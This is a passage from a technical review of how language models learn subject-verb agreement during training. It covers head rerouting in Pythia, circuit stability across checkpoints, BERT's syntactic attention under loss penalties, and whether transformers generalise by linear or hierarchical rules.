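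In Pythia-1B, the attention heads changed too. The table shows the scores of the three main heads at the last word. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. A dash means the head was not among the top five.

| Head | Step 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L15 H2 | 48.4% | 30.7% | 24.2% | 18.0% | 15.1% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
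| L15 H7 | 42.5% | 49.4% | 51.2% | 42.8% | 24.5% | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| L13 H7 | – | – | 11.5% | 21.6% | 41.1% | 54.9% | 67.1% |

L13 H7, the attention head in the final 18-neuron circuit, hardly mattered when the model first learned agreement. Yao and colleagues traced which head carried each neuron's effect at each checkpoint. Early in training, most of the top-ranked neurons acted through L15 H7. Later they acted through both heads, and by the end mainly through L13 H7.

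This rerouting doesn't require any change in the neurons at the subject. If L13 H7 learned to read the signal that L15 H7 was already using, the same neurons would start to act through L13 H7.

The change does give the model more layers in which to process the number after it arrives. Layer 15 is the last layer, so the neurons in layer 14 can't use what L15 H7 copies to the last word, but they can use the output of L13 H7. Several of the neurons that adjust the verb scores in the final circuit are in layer 14. But this advantage can't be a general explanation, because the leading head moved in different directions in the Pythia-410M runs. It changed in six of the ten runs, to an earlier layer in three, to a later layer in two and to another head of the same layer in one. In all ten runs, the set of the top three heads differed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

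At step 2,000, the two leading heads in layer 15 took grammatical number almost entirely from the subject's position, but L13 H7 later began to take some of it from the preposition. Swapping only what L13 H7 copies from the preposition had 0.1% of the full possible effect at step 2,000, 4% at step 18,000 and 18% at the end of training. A relay through words such as "near" therefore can't explain how the model first learned agreement, since accuracy was already 99.0% when this route had almost no effect.

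### Whether memorisation comes first

Yao and colleagues compare this history with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later replaces that solution with a sparser, more general circuit. Pythia-1B's circuit also came to use fewer neurons. But in grokking, performance on new examples improves when the general circuit takes over, while Pythia-1B already handled nearly all of the test pairs at step 2,000 and did slightly worse with the sparser circuit. Yao and colleagues' own, more modest hypothesis is that the early circuit forms by chance from features that happen to be useful, and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

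Some evidence from other constructions also counts against memorisation coming first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 Small as it learned which nouns suit which verbs. "Give" and "go" can both precede "to the", but "give" calls for a recipient and "go" for a place. If the model learned each verb separately, its predictions for verbs in the same class, such as "give" and "sell", should diverge before the two classes separate. Instead, the classes separated about 50 steps before the verbs within each class diverged. For another pair of classes, both changes began at the same time. The experiment doesn't involve grammatical number, but the result makes it less likely that transformers have to learn a construction word by word before they generalise.

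### A stable algorithm with changing parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits of attention heads and MLPs at many training checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They concluded that the algorithm a circuit carries out stays the same even when its components change.

They tested the algorithm itself only on a different task, in which a model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Models solve it in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group mostly copies "Mary" to the output. For each step, Tigges and colleagues calculated

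share = effect of the heads known to perform the step / effect of all heads that could contribute to it.

These shares generally stayed above 50% once the circuit had formed, with no dramatic shifts. Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model's performance held up because other heads took over.

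For subject-verb agreement, Tigges and colleagues measured performance, the size of the circuit and which components belonged to it. Larger models tended to have larger circuits (a correlation of 0.72), and components kept entering and leaving them during training. These results don't show whether the algorithm for agreement was stable.

The work on Pythia-1B partly fills this gap. At every checkpoint after step 1,000, neurons at the subject process number and a few late heads carry it to the last word. When L13 H7 replaces L15 H7, it does the same job, as replacement components do in the name task. The two studies agree at this level of description. Yao and colleagues can find fewer important neurons while Tigges and colleagues find no consistent trend in the number of heads and MLPs, because a layer's MLP counts as one component however many of its neurons matter.

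But "copy the subject's number to the verb" doesn't specify how the model identifies the subject. The early and late heads could use different cues, such as the noun's position or its grammatical role, and still appear to implement the same algorithm. Yao and colleagues tested their circuit on sentences such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors" only in the final model. Repeating that test at step 2,000 would show whether the early heads could already skip a first noun, like "office", that isn't the subject.

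### Syntactic attention in BERT

Interventions on a finished model can't show whether a component was necessary for learning, because a head may matter early in training and later become redundant. Timkey and Linzen tentatively explain the small effects of GPT-2's syntax heads this way. Researchers have to change the training to test what a model needs while it learns.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT. They studied syntactic attention, the tendency of some heads to attend from a word to the words linked to it in the dependency tree. To measure it, they chose the best head for each type of link and calculated how many links these heads recovered in total. To date sudden changes, they looked for the step *t* at which a measure *f* accelerates most, which is the maximum of

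[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)].

For example, if accuracy at equally spaced checkpoints is 50, 51, 60 and 66%, the break is at the second checkpoint, where the increase per interval goes from 1 to 9 points. This formula gives a break even for a fairly smooth curve, so the shape of the curve also matters.

In BERT, syntactic attention appeared abruptly in each of three runs, during a sharp drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP rose soon afterwards. Each step covers 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so the drop occurred between about 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens. The Pythia models learned agreement between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The similarity between these token ranges may be a coincidence, because the models differ in their data and in what they learn to predict.

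To test whether grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

*L* = *L*(prediction) + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*).

The sum runs over all pairs of words linked in the tree, and γ(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight that any head places between them, summed over both directions. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

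| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because rewarding syntactic attention raised the loss even more but left BLiMP accuracy unchanged. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the result doesn't support so strong a claim, since the penalised models still scored 67%, well above chance. Most of BLiMP tests constructions other than agreement, so the average is also weak evidence about agreement.

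Besides preventing heads from specialising, the penalty discourages every head from attending between a verb and its subject, which is the most direct way for number information to reach the verb. A model might therefore do worse because it lacks this information, whether or not it needs a separate head for each type of link. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in random seed, those with clearer syntactic attention weren't better at predicting words.

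The brief penalty on syntactic attention had a small benefit, which was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues argue that syntactic attention is a simple strategy that competes with other useful ones, and that delaying it gives the others time to develop. With the penalty in place, the loss began to drop at around step 6,000, which suggests that the model had learned another strategy. Lifting the penalty during this drop produced the worst models. When it was lifted much later, syntactic attention never appeared abruptly.

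### When a linear rule also fits

In most English sentences, the subject is the closest noun before the verb, so a linear rule based on word order usually gives the same verb form as a hierarchical rule based on structure. Researchers test which rule a network learns by training it only on sentences where both rules work, then testing it on sentences where they differ.

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained small transformers to convert one sentence into another. One task was to change the tense of a verb. The training set included past-tense sentences with modified subjects, such as "My newt near the elephants ran", but the model only had to copy these. Whenever it had to produce a present-tense verb, the subject was unmodified, as in "My newt". The subject was then always the closest noun before the verb, so the data didn't show whether the verb should agree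 with its subject or with the closest noun. Three other tasks followed the same design.

| Task | Test sentence | Answer under the linear rule | Answer under the hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the present tense | My newt near the elephants ran | My newt near the elephants *run* | My newt near the elephants *runs* |
| Form a question | The president who can smile will lead those who would sing | *Can* the president who smile will lead … | *Will* the president who can smile lead … |
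| Negate the main clause | Because the cat will swim the bird will sing | Because the cat will *not* swim … | … the bird will *not* sing |
| Interpret "himself" | The boy by the king sees himself | The king | The boy |

The transformers were nearly perfect on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on, but they overwhelmingly followed the linear rule on the test sentences. In the question task, the median share of first words that fitted the hierarchical rule was only 0.03% over ten runs. Some recurrent networks did better, with one kind scoring 32.9% on questions and LSTMs without attention interpreting "himself" correctly in 65.8% of cases. Petty and Frank conclude that transformers succeed on grammar tests because of large training sets rather than a built-in preference for hierarchical structure.

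Murty and colleagues reported the opposite outcome in 2023. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, transformers trained as language models on ambiguous data eventually switched from the linear rule to the hierarchical one.

The two results are compatible because the training differed in both length and type. Petty and Frank trained for at most 100 passes through the data and used early stopping, which normally ends a run when performance on held-out sentences stops improving. If the held-out sentences are as ambiguous as the training sentences, a model with the linear rule already gets them right, so early stopping ends the run before the model could switch to another rule.

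The type of training could matter because a language model has to predict every word, whereas Petty and Frank's models learned to produce an output from a complete input sentence. Recognising where the relative clause ends helps a language model predict the words of "The president who can smile will lead", even if no training example requires this for forming a question. A model that only converts sentences can copy the same words without analysing them. Since the studies differ in both respects, comparing them doesn't show which difference caused the switch.

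Ordinary text is less ambiguous than these training sets because it contains many sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are". The nearest-noun rule gives the correct verb in these sentences a low probability, and training corrects the error. This may be why the Pythia models stopped relying on the rule so early. In an ambiguous training set, the linear rule makes no errors, so a switch has to come from a bias in the model or the training procedure toward the hierarchical rule.

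The success of the Pythia models is therefore weak evidence for such a preference. The models may also have learned a more accurate linear rule, such as skipping nouns that follow a preposition. A more informative experiment would remove every sentence with a noun between subject and verb from a large corpus, train a language model on the rest, and test it on "The keys to the cabinet". Results for other constructions suggest that the model might do better than the nearest-noun rule. Jumelet and colleagues' LSTMs recognised contexts that allow "any" and "ever", even when they had never seen such words in those contexts. Jian and Manning cite work from 2024 in which language models generalised to structures missing from their training data.
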